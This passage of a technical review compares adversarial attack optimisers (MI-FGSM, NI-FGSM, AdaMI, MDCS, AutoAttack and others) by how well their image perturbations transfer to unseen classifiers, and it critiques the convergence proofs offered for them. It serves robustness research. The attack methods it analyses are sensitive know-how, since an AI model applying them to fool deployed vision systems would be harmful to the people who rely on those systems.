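The look-ahead did not improve transfer to adversarially trained networks and may have slightly reduced it. On one of these networks, the average over four surrogates was 18.0% for NI-FGSM and 19.2% for MI-FGSM. Bao and colleagues conclude that the look-ahead steadies the gradient but tends to reduce generalisation. If so, an optimiser that they describe as converging faster transfers worse to targets that differ more from the surrogate.

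Such small differences are weak support for that conclusion. A success rate near 15% on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.1 points, which is larger than most of the individual gaps. The agreement in direction across all twelve pairs is more persuasive, although the pairs share images and involve related networks. In the 2025 paper, Tao and colleagues tested examples from ResNet-34 on nine defended or adversarially trained targets. NI-FGSM was ahead on four, behind on four and level on one, so it does not always transfer worse.

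The 2025 paper also compares the attacks on an ensemble of Inception-v3, Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2. Each attack targets all three surrogates at once by averaging their outputs before the final conversion to probabilities. NI-FGSM fooled ResNet-101 on 29.5% of images and MI-FGSM on 32.2%. NI-FGSM's success rate was also 0.2 to 1.3 points lower on each surrogate. The attack that did worse on the surrogates also transferred worse, as one would expect if better optimisation led to better transfer.

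With an ensemble of four surrogates, however, Wang, Lin and colleagues found that an improvement on the surrogates had almost no effect on three adversarially trained targets. NI-FGSM did at least as well as MI-FGSM on every surrogate, and on Inception-ResNet-v2 it raised success from 95.0% to 99.2%. Its success on the three targets differed from MI-FGSM's by only +1.5, −0.6 and −0.9 percentage points.

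Wang and He, and later Bao and colleagues, tested NI-FGSM on the same four single surrogates. In both studies, its white-box success improved most on Inception-ResNet-v2, by 1.2 points in the first and 0.9 in the second. Its transfer to ordinary networks improved least from that surrogate, by an average of 1.6 and 2.8 points, compared with average gains of between 5 and 8 points from the other three. These results do not show a positive relationship between white-box success and transfer, though four surrogates are too few to establish a negative one, and white-box success is a crude measure of optimisation.

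Bao and colleagues, like Wang and He, mention Nesterov's faster convergence as a reason to expect better transfer. The loss curves published by Tao and colleagues compare MI-FGSM with AdaMI, so they can't show whether NI-FGSM increases the loss faster.

### Enhanced momentum

Wang, Lin and colleagues asked whether the accumulated gradient is the best direction in which to look ahead. They first tried an attack called PI-FGSM, which looks ahead along the previous step's gradient alone. They then built EMI-FGSM (enhanced momentum), which samples several points along a similar line. At each step it does the following:

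1. It places 11 points on a line through the current image, in the direction of the previous step's average gradient. The points are evenly spaced, at multiples of that gradient from −7 to 7.
2. It computes the gradient at every point and averages the 11 results.
3. It adds the normalised average to the accumulated gradient and takes a sign step, as in MI-FGSM.

With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, ε = 16 and ten iterations, the results were:

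| Attack | Gradients computed per run | Inception-v3 (surrogate) | Inception-v4 | One adversarially trained Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 10 | 100% | 44.5% | 13.4% |
| NI-FGSM | 10 | 100% | 51.9% | 13.4% |
| PI-FGSM | 10 | 100% | 60.2% | 14.9% |
| EMI-FGSM | 110 | 100% | 72.7% | 20.3% |

PI-FGSM's result casts doubt on the idea that Nesterov's method helps because of its convergence rate. PI-FGSM uses the same amount of computation as NI-FGSM and improves on it by 8.3 points on Inception-v4, roughly as much as NI-FGSM improves on MI-FGSM. But it doesn't use the direction that Nesterov's method prescribes, so Nesterov's classical rate doesn't apply to it. A more likely explanation is that taking the gradient somewhere other than the current image helps, whether or not the loss increases faster. Without loss curves, though, PI-FGSM may also increase the loss faster.

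EMI-FGSM gains more, and its gain is also large with ensembles. With four surrogates, it fooled the same adversarially trained Inception-v3 on 69.0% of images, against 39.7% for MI-FGSM. The EMI-FGSM paper attributes the gain to averaging, which it says stabilises the direction and finds better local maxima. It also repeats the claim that looking ahead lets NI-FGSM converge faster, but the tables for its main comparison give success rates rather than surrogate losses.

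EMI-FGSM probably doesn't converge faster than MI-FGSM per gradient evaluation. After ten evaluations, MI-FGSM has finished its run, while EMI-FGSM has not yet taken its first step. A fair test would give both attacks 110 gradients. The extra steps probably wouldn't let MI-FGSM close the whole gap in transfer, since Dong and colleagues found that its transfer stayed roughly level as they added iterations, though they stopped at ten. EMI-FGSM may therefore find more transferable examples because it uses its gradients for something other than increasing the loss quickly.

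### Variance tuning

Wang and He motivate their attack, VMI-FGSM, with an explicit argument about convergence. Networks normally learn by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a small random sample of the training data. These estimates vary from sample to sample, which slows convergence, so researchers have developed methods to reduce the variance. Wang and He apply variance reduction to attacks, and cite Nesterov's method as a case where better convergence was accompanied by better transfer.

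The analogy is loose. An attack on one fixed surrogate has no random sample of training data, so its gradient is exact. Wang and He instead define "gradient variance" as the difference between the average gradient around an image and the gradient at the image itself:

V(x) = average of ∇J(x + r_i, y) over 20 random changes r_i, minus ∇J(x, y).

Each random change moves every pixel by up to 24 levels, 1.5 times the budget ε. At each step, the attack adds the V from the previous step to the current gradient, normalises the sum and accumulates it as MI-FGSM does. The attack borrows from variance reduction methods used in training. According to the paper, those methods are meant to accelerate convergence, while the attack is meant to make adversarial examples more transferable.

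The formula suggests a reason why it might work without any acceleration. The adjusted gradient at step t is

∇J(x_t, y) + V(x_{t−1}) = average gradient around x_{t−1} + [∇J(x_t, y) − ∇J(x_{t−1}, y)].

If the gradient changes little from one step to the next, the part in brackets is small and the attack mostly follows the neighbourhood average. That average is the gradient of the surrogate loss averaged over the neighbourhood, so the attack is then climbing a smoothed version of the loss, in which narrow peaks are lower. Because VMI-FGSM effectively changes the loss being maximised, its success can't be attributed to faster convergence alone.

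VMI-FGSM transfers much better than MI-FGSM. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, it raised success against Inception-v4 from 43.6% to 71.7%, and against an adversarially trained Inception-v3 from 13.1% to 32.8%. Across the four surrogates, its white-box success stayed within 0.1 percentage points of MI-FGSM's. VMI-FGSM computes 21 gradients per step instead of one, so a ten-step run needs about 210.

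Wang and He also added variance tuning to NI-FGSM, producing VNI-FGSM. Their results bear on Bao and colleagues' claim that the look-ahead sacrifices generalisation. Against adversarially trained networks, the look-ahead lowered success by an average of 0.6 points without variance tuning but raised it by an average of 1.0 point with tuning, helping in nine of the twelve pairs. On ordinary networks, the look-ahead with tuning still added 4.6 points. The small loss that Bao and colleagues observed therefore depends on what else the attack does to the gradient.

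Tao and colleagues later tested both EMI-FGSM and VMI-FGSM with their three-network ensemble and ε = 8, where white-box success leaves a little more room for differences:

| Attack | Success on the three surrogates | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 97.5%, 95.7%, 93.1% | 32.2% |
| VMI-FGSM | 97.6%, 95.9%, 92.2% | 41.3% |
| EMI-FGSM | 98.7%, 98.5%, 98.2% | 47.5% |

EMI-FGSM did better than MI-FGSM on the surrogates and on the target. VMI-FGSM gained 9.1 points on the target with almost no overall change on the surrogates. Both attacks also altered the images more. In the ResNet-34 tests, FID was 43.4 for EMI-FGSM and 40.5 for VMI-FGSM, against 30.3 for MI-FGSM. The size and shape of the perturbation could therefore explain the extra transfer, as could any difference in how fast the attacks raise the surrogate loss.

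## Do optimisers with better convergence guarantees transfer better?

Neither MI-FGSM nor NI-FGSM has a proof that it approaches the highest surrogate loss in the box. Since 2020, researchers have built attacks from optimisers that have such proofs, or that have a reputation for converging well in training. If faster convergence leads to better transfer, replacing an optimiser that can stall with one that can't should raise transfer success. For four of these attacks, the papers also plot surrogate loss against the number of steps, a measurement missing from most of the momentum and Nesterov papers.

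### How sign steps can stall

Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues (2019), in *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes*, studied signSGD, a training method that updates a network's weights with sign steps. They found simple convex functions on which it never reaches the minimum. One such function has two variables:

f(x₁, x₂) = c|x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂|, with c between 0 and 1.

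The minimum is 0, at x₁ = x₂ = 0. Minimising f is the same problem as maximising −f, which is concave. Away from the lines where one of the absolute values is zero, the gradient of f is

(cs + d, cs − d),

where s is the sign of x₁ + x₂ and d is the sign of x₁ − x₂. Because c is less than 1, d outweighs cs and the two entries always have opposite signs. A sign step therefore lowers one variable and raises the other by the same amount, so x₁ + x₂ never changes.

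Suppose c = 0.1, the search starts at (2, 1) and each step moves both variables by 0.2. The value of f falls from 1.3 to 0.9 to 0.5, then stays at 0.5 while the point jumps back and forth across the line x₁ = x₂. Shorter steps would bring f closer to 0.3 but not below it, because x₁ + x₂ is still 3. Ordinary gradient descent does better because its gradient entries are 1.1 and −0.9, so it lowers x₁ slightly more than it raises x₂, and the sum gradually shrinks. Taking the sign discards the difference between 1.1 and 0.9, which is the only information in the gradient about x₁ + x₂.

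Momentum can recover that information. In MI-FGSM with μ = 1, the gradient parts from d cancel as the point crosses the line, while the small parts from cs add up. From the same starting point, both entries of the accumulated gradient are positive by the sixth step, and x₁ + x₂ falls for the first time. The example therefore proves that I-FGSM can stall, but not that MI-FGSM can. Tao and colleagues nevertheless cite it against sign-based attacks in general in their 2026 paper. In their 2025 paper, they note that sign steps can converge under stronger assumptions, such as a smooth loss.

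Stalling can also be described in terms of step size. For a pixel with gradient g_i, a sign step is equivalent to a gradient step with step size α/|g_i|. If the gradient shrinks from 0.5 to 0.01 as the pixel nears its best value, the step size grows from 2α to 100α. Convergence proofs for gradient methods usually require step sizes that shrink. In MI-FGSM, the accumulated gradient replaces g_i. Tao and colleagues (2026) plotted the step size of one randomly chosen pixel, and it fluctuated without steadily declining in both I-FGSM and MI-FGSM.

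### Adam and its relatives

Adam keeps running averages of each coordinate's gradient and squared gradient. It moves the coordinate by the step size α times the first average divided by the square root of the second. A coordinate with a steady gradient moves by about α, and one whose gradient keeps changing sign moves less.

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer*, reasoned that Adam should help transfer because it converges better than momentum in training. Their attack, AI-FGM, uses Adam and also shortens its steps over time, so that the first of ten is about three times as long as the last. Before clipping, the steps have the same total L2 length as MI-FGSM's. From Inception-v3 to Inception-v4, AI-FGM had a transfer success rate of 60.7%, against 54.3% for MI-FGSM. Across four surrogates, it beat MI-FGSM on every ordinary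 target, by an average of 3.4 points, and on every adversarially trained target, by an average of 3.1 points. These results fit the idea that better convergence improves transfer, but the main comparison reports only success rates, not convergence. AI-FGM also changes the direction and relative lengths of the steps, which could explain the gain instead.

Two of the same researchers later helped build an attack based on AdaBelief, a variant of Adam that takes shorter steps when the gradient differs from its recent average.

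In 2018, Sashank Reddi and colleagues found a gap in Adam's convergence proof and showed that Adam can fail to converge even on a convex problem, because its step sizes can grow again. Their fix, AMSGrad, divides by the largest average of squared gradients so far, which keeps the step sizes from growing. Bao and colleagues built attacks from Adam and AMSGrad and compared them with the momentum attacks. They also introduced NAI-FGM, which adds Nesterov's look-ahead to Adam. The averages below cover four surrogates.

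| Attack | Inception-v3 to Inception-v4 | Average, ordinary targets | Average, adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 44.1% | 48.1% | 15.1% |
| Adam | 45.1% | 47.8% | 15.1% |
| AMSGrad | 43.6% | 47.6% | 15.1% |
| NI-FGSM | 52.1% | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| NAI-FGM | 59.7% | 60.9% | 17.2% |

AMSGrad has a better convergence proof than Adam, but its adversarial examples transfer no better, and neither optimiser's examples transfer better than MI-FGSM's. The similarity between Adam and AMSGrad is unsurprising, because AMSGrad corrects a flaw that matters in long runs, and the correction hardly affects a ten-step attack. AMSGrad scales its steps using the largest average of squared gradients so far, while Adam uses the current average. With the usual setting, each step keeps 99.9% of the old average, so the average can fall by at most 0.1% per step, and over ten steps the largest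 and current averages are almost the same.

NAI-FGM's large gain comes from combining Adam with the look-ahead. Bao and colleagues attribute it to Nesterov's faster convergence and to setting each pixel's step size from past gradients. As with PI-FGSM, though, the benefit may come from computing the gradient at a point away from the current image rather than from raising the surrogate loss sooner. NAI-FGM computes the gradient at the point it would reach by repeating its last move, so its look-ahead is about as long as a normal step. The look-ahead in NI-FGSM's printed formula is negligible by comparison. The comparison includes no loss curves that could separate the two explanations.

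### Similar guarantees with opposite results

In their 2023 paper, Tao and colleagues replaced the sign with an average of past squared gradients and kept the original form of heavy-ball momentum:

x_{t+1} = Clip( x_t + (α/√t) · ∇J(x_t, y)/√v_t + μ(x_t − x_{t−1}) ).

Here v_t is the average squared gradient of each pixel so far, and the division is done separately for each pixel. They called the attack AdaMI-FGM and proved that it converges when the loss is concave. In their plots for four networks, its loss consistently rose faster than MI-FGSM's.

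AdaMI-FGM converged faster but did not transfer better overall. It raised success on Inception-v4 from 44.0% to 46.2% with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, but lowered success on ResNet-101 from 46.1% to 38.2% with Inception-ResNet-v2 as the surrogate. It did worse than MI-FGSM on every adversarially trained target. Tao and colleagues concluded that solving the optimisation problem more accurately does not imply better transfer, and blamed the loss function for the results.

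This is strong evidence against a simple link, because the loss curves and transfer rates come from the same paper and cover the same two attacks. It doesn't explain why AdaMI-FGM converged faster. This version of AdaMI-FGM uses a separately tuned α of 1/16. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, its first step moves each pixel by 16 levels, which is the whole budget. If they run from −1 to 1, the step is 8 levels. MI-FGSM's first step is 1.6 levels, so bigger steps may largely explain AdaMI-FGM's early lead.

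Results for the version without momentum also suggest that step size strongly affects transfer. With α = 1/16, adversarial examples made on Inception-v3 fooled Inception-v4 45.7% of the time, compared with 21.2% for I-FGSM. Tao and colleagues (2025) tested essentially the same method under the name AdaGrad, but set α to a tenth of the budget. With ResNet-34 as the surrogate, AdaGrad's success rate on Inception-v3 was 21.4%, barely above I-FGSM's 20.6%. The method therefore doubled transfer in one paper and hardly changed it in the other, with the same convergence guarantee in both, though the budget and the networks also differed.

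Long and colleagues proposed a close relative, AdaMSI-FGM, in 2024. They proved that for a concave loss, its regret over T steps grows no faster than √T. Regret is the gap between the best loss in the box and the loss at the current image, summed over all steps, so the average gap per step shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T. Earlier analyses of Adam-type methods with constant momentum had an extra logarithmic factor in the regret bound.

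The main difference from AdaMI-FGM is the momentum factor. AdaMI-FGM used a constant μ of 0.07, so each move kept only 7% of the one before. AdaMSI-FGM sets the factor afresh at each step:

β_t = s_{t−1}/(s_t + 1), where s_t = λ^{t/2} · ‖∇J(x_t, y)‖₁.

The experiments used λ = 0.6, which makes β_t about 1.29 while the gradient is large and steady, so moves can keep getting longer. The power of λ reduces s_t over time, and momentum eventually fades.

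Both papers used the same four surrogates and the same three adversarially trained targets, so their results are easy to compare. The table gives each attack's transfer success minus MI-FGSM's.

| Attack | Ordinary targets | Pairs in which it was higher | Adversarially trained targets | Pairs in which it was higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaMI-FGM | −0.4 points | 6 of 12 | −4.7 points | 0 of 12 |
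| AdaMSI-FGM | −0.7 points | 6 of 12 | +2.2 points | 12 of 12 |

AdaMSI-FGM improved transfer to adversarially trained networks, while another attack with nearly the same convergence guarantee reduced it. AdaMSI-FGM's stronger momentum may explain the difference, since the two attacks scale their gradients in much the same way. Although AdaMSI-FGM transferred better than MI-FGSM to these networks, it fooled each of the four surrogates slightly less often, by 0.6 to 2.8 points.

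Long and colleagues plot loss only for AdaMSI-FGM and I-FGSM. I-FGSM's loss levels off while AdaMSI-FGM's continues to improve. In a separate test with ε = 4 and eight networks, AdaMSI-FGM transferred better than PGD, which is I-FGSM with a random start, for every pair of networks. From ResNet-34 to EfficientNet, success rose from 36.6% to 51.2%. So AdaMSI-FGM showed both better convergence and better transfer than plain iteration. But momentum alone roughly doubles I-FGSM's transfer. AdaMSI-FGM also uses momentum, so the comparison with MI-FGSM is more informative, but the paper gives no loss curve for MI-FGSM.

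### AdaMI

AdaMI, published in December 2025, provides the most direct evidence for the claim. Despite its name, it is a different attack from AdaMI-FGM. It starts from MI-FGSM and replaces only the sign. In their 2025 paper, Tao and colleagues define it by three lines:

g_{t+1} = μ_t g_t + ∇J(x_t, y)/‖∇J(x_t, y)‖₁

v_{t+1} = βv_t + (1 − β)g_{t+1}²

x_{t+1} = Clip( x_t + α_t · g_{t+1}/√v_{t+1} ).

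The first line is MI-FGSM's accumulated gradient. The second computes v, a running average of the accumulated gradient's square for each pixel, whereas Adam would average the square of the current gradient. The third divides the accumulated gradient by the square root of v, after adding a tiny constant to v to prevent division by zero. If β = 0, v contains only the current square, so the division gives the accumulated gradient's sign and AdaMI becomes MI-FGSM apart from its step-size schedule. If β is larger, a pixel whose accumulated gradient is shrinking changes less, because v still reflects the gradient's earlier size.

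The theorem assumes a concave loss and bounded gradients. It sets α_t = α/√t and μ_t = μλ^{t−1}, with λ below 1, so both the steps and the momentum fade. If x* is the best image in the box and x̄_T is the average of the images visited, then

J(x*) − J(x̄_T) ≤ C · (‖g_{1:T,1}‖ + … + ‖g_{1:T,n}‖)/T,

where C is a constant, n is the number of pixel values and ‖g_{1:T,i}‖ is the square root of the sum of pixel i's squared accumulated gradients over all T steps. If a pixel's accumulated gradient never exceeds some size G, its term is at most G√T. Dividing by T then gives a rate of 1/√T. The bound is tighter if many pixels have gradients near zero most of the time.

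AdaMI's measured speed is more relevant to transfer than this convergence rate, and its surrogate loss rises consistently faster than MI-FGSM's. With ResNet-34 as the surrogate and ε = 8, AdaMI's success rate on Inception-v3 was 38.4%, against 36.8% for MI-FGSM. The 1.6-point difference is about one standard error of a single success rate on 1,000 images. The gain was 3.4 points on MobileNet-v2 and 1.0 point on each of the transformer-based networks ConViT and Visformer. The gains are all in the same direction, so chance is unlikely to explain them. The largest gain was on a set of Chinese traffic signs, where success on VGG-16 rose from 23.9% to 32.3%, though on ResNet-101 it rose only from 8.2% to 9.5%.

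The results with an ensemble of three surrogates fit the claim less well. AdaMI did better than MI-FGSM on each surrogate, for example raising the success rate on Inception-ResNet-v2 from 93.1% to 96.2%. On ResNet-101, which was outside the ensemble, the success rate rose only from 32.2% to 32.5%. It rose by 2.8 percentage points on one adversarially trained target and stayed at 48.0% on another.

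AdaMI also outperformed MI-FGSM in white-box attacks on PrismVLM, a model that answers questions about images. It reduced the model's accuracy to 21.5%, compared with 26.0% for MI-FGSM. This is further evidence that AdaMI is the better optimiser on the network whose gradients it uses. Tao and colleagues describe it as particularly suited to white-box attacks, and say that transfer also depends on other factors, such as the loss function and the form of the perturbation.

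AdaMI raises the loss sooner than MI-FGSM, but it also changes the images more. The FID between clean and altered images was 34.6 for AdaMI and 30.3 for MI-FGSM. One possible reason is that AdaMI starts with bigger steps. The average v in its update rule starts at zero, so after the first step it equals (1 − β) times the squared gradient, and every pixel moves by α/√(1 − β), which is 3.2α if β = 0.9. The authors chose β by a search that took transfer into account. The bigger steps may partly explain why AdaMI raises the loss faster, and they may improve transfer by using more of the perturbation budget.

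MI-FGSM can transfer better than AdaMI in shorter runs, which Tao and colleagues attribute to MI-FGSM taking larger steps in those runs. The convergence guarantee concerns large T, so a ranking that depends on step length at small T is hard to attribute to it.

In the AdaMI experiments, changing where the gradient was taken affected transfer far more than using a step-size rule with a convergence proof. AdaMI's step-size rule was also added to seven other attacks. On Inception-v3, it raised the success of NCS, which takes gradients at many neighbouring images, from 62.8% to 64.5%, and that of the variance-tuned attack VMI-FGSM from 48.4% to 49.0%. Replacing MI-FGSM with NCS raised success by 26 points but took about 14 times as long to run.

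### Decreasing step sizes for each pixel

The 2026 paper by Tao and colleagues takes the idea of shrinking steps further. MDCS, short for monotonically decreasing coordinate-wise step sizes, prevents any pixel's step size from growing. Added to MI-FGSM, it becomes MDCS-MI. Each pixel has a scale factor d_i, which starts at 1. After updating the accumulated gradient m, the attack does the following:

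d_i ← min( d_i, 1/|m_i| ), and then x_i ← Clip( x_i + α_t d_i m_i ).

With the minimum, MDCS-MI moves the pixel by α_t times m_i, divided by the largest |m_i| so far or by 1, whichever is greater. Using 1/|m_i| alone would give the sign step. Suppose a pixel's accumulated gradient takes the values 2, 4, 1 and −1. MI-FGSM moves the pixel up by α three times, then down by α. MDCS-MI moves it up by α twice, then up by α/4 and down by α/4, because its steps, unlike sign steps, shrink when the accumulated gradient weakens.

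Gradient scaling matters even more here than in NI-FGSM. The printed algorithm divides each gradient by the sum of its absolute values, which makes nearly every |m_i| tiny. The scale factors would then stay at 1, and the average pixel would move by at most about 0.002 levels over ten steps. That would have almost no effect, so the experiments probably divided by the mean, as Torchattacks does.

The 1/√T bound for MDCS-MI requires a base step α_t of γ/√t, where γ is a constant, and momentum that decays over time.

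In the motivating experiment, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Inception-v3 as the target and ε = 16, I-FGSM's transfer success fell from 37.1% at 2 steps to 15.5% at 20. Tao and colleagues see the drop as a sign of instability, with the attack overshooting or swinging around the best point. But their I-FGSM sets the step size to ε divided by the number of steps, so each step is 8 pixel levels in the 2-step attack and 0.8 in the 20-step attack. Transfer was therefore lower with the smaller steps, which should overshoot less.

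Their other explanation, that I-FGSM and MI-FGSM overfit to the surrogate, is more plausible. They based it on plots of the loss on ResNet-50 and on a target, Visformer. If the attack failed to converge, a better optimiser would find a higher surrogate loss and might transfer better, but if it overfits, raising that loss further need not help. A method that reduces overfitting might transfer better without converging faster.

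With ten steps, MDCS-MI examples made on ResNet-50 had a 41.3% success rate against Inception-v3, compared with 36.3% for MI-FGSM. MDCS-MI transferred better than MI-FGSM in all 18 pairs tested (three surrogates with six targets each), by an average of 3.5 points. Its success rate also varied less with the number of steps. The MDCS rule also helped attacks on models that match images with captions. When examples made on one such model, ALBEF, were used against another, CLIP, adding MDCS to a strong existing attack raised the success rate from 54.2% to 60.3% for retrieving text from an image.

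Adding MDCS to MEF, an attack that averages gradients from sampled neighbouring images, gave mixed results. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it raised success on four of the six targets but lowered success on ViT-B, a vision transformer, from 65.3% to 58.7%, even though white-box success rose from 99.3% to 100%. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, it raised success on ViT-B from 31.9% to 34.8%, so the step-size rule doesn't consistently help or harm transfer to that network.

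MDCS-MI's steady gain over MI-FGSM may come from larger steps. Its base step in the experiments was εγ/T, with γ chosen by a search between 2 and 4. For ten steps and ε = 16, this gives steps of 3.2 to 6.4 levels, compared with 1.6 for MI-FGSM. A pixel that kept moving in one direction at that rate would reach the edge of the box in three to five steps instead of ten. MI-FGSM usually leaves about a third of the budget unused, so larger steps could increase the perturbation considerably.

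An experiment on γ supports this concern. The success rate rose as γ increased from 0.25 and levelled off at about 47% once γ exceeded 2. The main comparison reports 41.3% for what appears to be the same pair of networks, and the paper does not explain the difference. The comparisons used MI-FGSM with its standard step size. Running it with steps two to four times longer and the same clipping would show how much of the gain comes from decreasing the step sizes and how much from starting with larger ones.

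### From the theorem to the transfer rate

Even if the measured gains were larger, the theorems would not predict them. A rate of 1/√T guarantees convergence but not acceleration, and ordinary gradient ascent with suitably shrinking steps achieves the same rate for concave functions. Researchers call the rate optimal because no gradient method can guarantee a better one for all concave functions. It is slower than Nesterov's 1/T², which applies only to smooth functions. An attack with this guarantee cannot stall forever on a concave loss, but it may not be faster than MI-FGSM on a given image.

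The bounds for AdaMI and MDCS-MI apply to the average of all the images visited, but both attacks output the last one. If the loss is concave, the average image has a loss at least as high as the mean loss of those images. A real network's loss is generally not concave, so an average of several good adversarial examples could be worse than any of them.

Concavity is a doubtful assumption here. The AdaMI and MDCS papers justify it by the small size of the box and by noting that a successful adversarial example has a higher loss than the original. But a higher loss doesn't imply concavity, since a function can rise while curving upwards, as x² does for positive x. If a network's logits were exactly linear in the pixels, the cross-entropy loss would be convex, the opposite of what the theorems require. The usual justification for FGSM also assumes approximate linearity over a small box, so this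 case is plausible.

The bounds also don't reflect the benefit of momentum. In the MDCS proof, increasing the momentum parameter makes the bound looser. Long and colleagues note that removing momentum from AdaMSI-FGM leaves the worst-case rate of its regret bound unchanged. Choosing an attack by the tightness of its bound would therefore mean giving up momentum, the change to the optimiser that most reliably improves transfer.

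The MDCS bound is also too loose to distinguish between attacks that stop after ten steps. If the absolute values of the gradient's entries never sum to more than M, a concave loss cannot vary by more than 2εM across the box, whatever the optimiser does. With 150,528 pixel values and the published momentum settings, the published bound is over a billion times larger than 2εM for any choice of γ. It shrinks only as 1/√T, so it would take about 10²⁰ steps to fall below 2εM. A more careful proof could reduce the bound's constants.

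Finally, some of the published success rates come from versions of the attacks that the convergence proofs do not cover. For MDCS-MI, the theorem has the base step shrink in proportion to 1/√t, so the tenth would be about a third as long as the first. The experiments kept it constant, so only the factors d_i could shrink. Long and colleagues also used a constant base step in their eight-network experiments, although their theorem requires a decreasing one.

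## When does a stronger optimiser transfer worse?

The oldest evidence against the claim is from 2016, when Kurakin and colleagues found that adversarial examples made in a single step transferred better than those made in many small steps, although the many-step attacks fooled the surrogate more often. They suggested that an attack's success on the surrogate and its transfer might be inversely related. The attacks they compared differed in the number of steps rather than the speed of the optimiser, but with a faster optimiser, transfer might start to worsen after fewer steps.

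### One step against many

With ε = 16, Kurakin and colleagues found that 47% of the FGSM examples that fooled Inception v3 also fooled Inception v4, compared with 33% for the basic iterative attack. Over all 1,000 images, the rates were 45% and 42%, so most of the 14-point gap came from counting only the examples that fooled Inception v3.

The gap reappears under a stricter definition of success. The same paper reports top-5 errors, which count an image as misclassified only if the correct label is not among the network's five most likely labels. The table shows both kinds of error over all images, with Inception v3 as the surrogate. The "twin" is a second Inception v3, trained from different random weights and with the training images in a different order.

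| Attack | Error counted | Surrogate | Twin | Inception v4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Top-1 | 65% | 52% | 45% |
| Basic iterative | Top-1 | 78% | 51% | 42% |
| FGSM | Top-5 | 46% | 28% | 22% |
| Basic iterative | Top-5 | 76% | 17% | 13% |

On the top-5 count, FGSM transferred better by 6 to 12 percentage points for all twelve pairs of different networks. These figures include every image, so the choice of denominator can't explain the difference.

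The twin's results are the most informative because it shares the surrogate's architecture and training set. Pushing the correct label out of the top five usually takes a higher loss than pushing it out of first place. The iterative attack pushed it out of the top five for 76% of images on the surrogate but only 17% on the twin, and Inception v3 makes a top-5 error on about 6% of clean images. Most of the iterative attack's extra success must therefore have depended on the surrogate's particular weights. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative methods may overfit to specific network parameters, but they did not study this further.

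Lin and colleagues later compared NI-FGSM with several older attacks, using Inception-v3 as the surrogate. The last column below shows their average results across three adversarially trained networks.

| Attack | Inception-v3 (surrogate) | Inception-v4 | ResNet-101 | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 67.1% | 26.7% | 24.4% | 8.3% |
| I-FGSM | 99.9% | 20.7% | 15.3% | 4.1% |
| PGD | 99.5% | 17.3% | 13.1% | 4.9% |
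| C&W | 100.0% | 18.4% | 14.3% | 3.7% |
| NI-FGSM | 100.0% | 52.6% | 41.0% | 10.7% |

FGSM failed to fool the surrogate on a third of the images, yet it fooled every target more often than I-FGSM, PGD or C&W did. This seems to fit the inverse relationship that Kurakin and colleagues suspected, but the three stronger attacks differ from FGSM in other ways besides strength.

C&W, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, minimises the size of the change minus a constant times the surrogate loss, so it looks for a change just large enough to fool the surrogate. An attack that leaves much of the budget unused by design will probably transfer badly, however well its optimiser works.

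PGD's random start can also leave part of the budget unused. If PGD takes ten steps of 1.6 levels, as I-FGSM usually does, a pixel that starts 10 levels in the wrong direction can end at most 6 levels in the right one. Averaged over all starting points, a pixel whose gradient never changed sign would end 12 levels from its original value, instead of the 16 it would reach without the random start.

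Even FGSM's advantage over I-FGSM may come partly from size, because FGSM has no reversed steps and uses practically the whole budget.

Stronger optimisers transferred worse only among the attacks without momentum. NI-FGSM, which uses momentum, fooled the surrogate on every image and transferred to Inception-v4 about twice as often as FGSM. Against adversarially trained networks, however, it was only 2.4 points ahead of FGSM.

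### Attacks built for reliability

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published two stronger white-box attacks in 2020 to measure how robust a network is. Auto-PGD (APGD) adjusts PGD's step size during the run, based on the total number of steps allowed and the progress so far. AutoAttack combines APGD with other attacks. If better optimisation on the surrogate led to better transfer, both should transfer better than I-FGSM.

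AutoAttack is a stronger attack than I-FGSM, but it transferred worse in the 2026 MDCS experiments by Tao and colleagues. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ε = 16, its success rate was 2.3 to 4.6 percentage points lower than I-FGSM's on all six targets. AutoAttack fooled Inception-v3 on 13.9% of images, compared with 18.5% for I-FGSM and 36.3% for MI-FGSM.

Tao and colleagues used ResNet-34 and ε = 8 in their AdaMI experiments. FID again measures how much each attack altered the images.

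| Attack | Inception-v3 | DenseNet-121 | Swin-T | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 20.7% | 21.5% | 10.7% | 10.1 |
| APGD | 20.8% | 22.2% | 11.5% | 10.5 |
| I-FGSM | 20.6% | 24.9% | 13.5% | 11.7 |
| AdaGrad | 21.4% | 28.4% | 14.4% | 13.5 |
| MI-FGSM | 36.8% | 47.2% | 26.0% | 30.3 |

On Inception-v3, the first three attacks are within 0.2 points of one another, which may conceal a real difference. I-FGSM's 20.6% is higher than its 18.5% in the MDCS experiments, which used twice the budget but a different surrogate. Perhaps this Inception-v3 misclassifies a fair number of the images regardless of the attack, which would give all weak attacks similar scores. However, Tao and colleagues chose images that their networks could classify correctly, which makes this explanation less likely.

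The more an attack in the table changed the images, as measured by FID, the better it transferred to DenseNet-121 and Swin-T, from AutoAttack at the low end to MI-FGSM at the high end. PGD, which is not in the table, is an exception. Its FID of 13.0 is higher than I-FGSM's, but it transferred worse to both networks. Its random start may explain this, since random noise changes an image without pushing it towards misclassification.

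These results are weaker evidence against the claim than they first appear. AutoAttack fooled the surrogate on 99.5% of images in one set of experiments and 99.6% in the other, and I-FGSM on 99.7% and 99.6%. AutoAttack's extra reliability matters against networks with defences, but I-FGSM already succeeds on almost every image against an ordinary ResNet. Success rates this close to 100% don't show which attack reached the higher surrogate loss, so AutoAttack may not have been the stronger optimiser in that sense.

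AutoAttack may also transfer badly because it stops too soon. A robustness test needs only one misclassified version of each image, so an attack can stop raising the loss once the surrogate is wrong. Stopping there leaves the image just across the surrogate's decision boundary, and another network's boundary may lie slightly further away. The success rates do not show whether AutoAttack stopped this early. Its low FID is consistent with early stopping, but APGD's adjustable steps could also produce smaller changes. If early stopping is the cause, AutoAttack transfers poorly because it optimises too little, not because it overfits.

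### Which steps carry transferable gradients?

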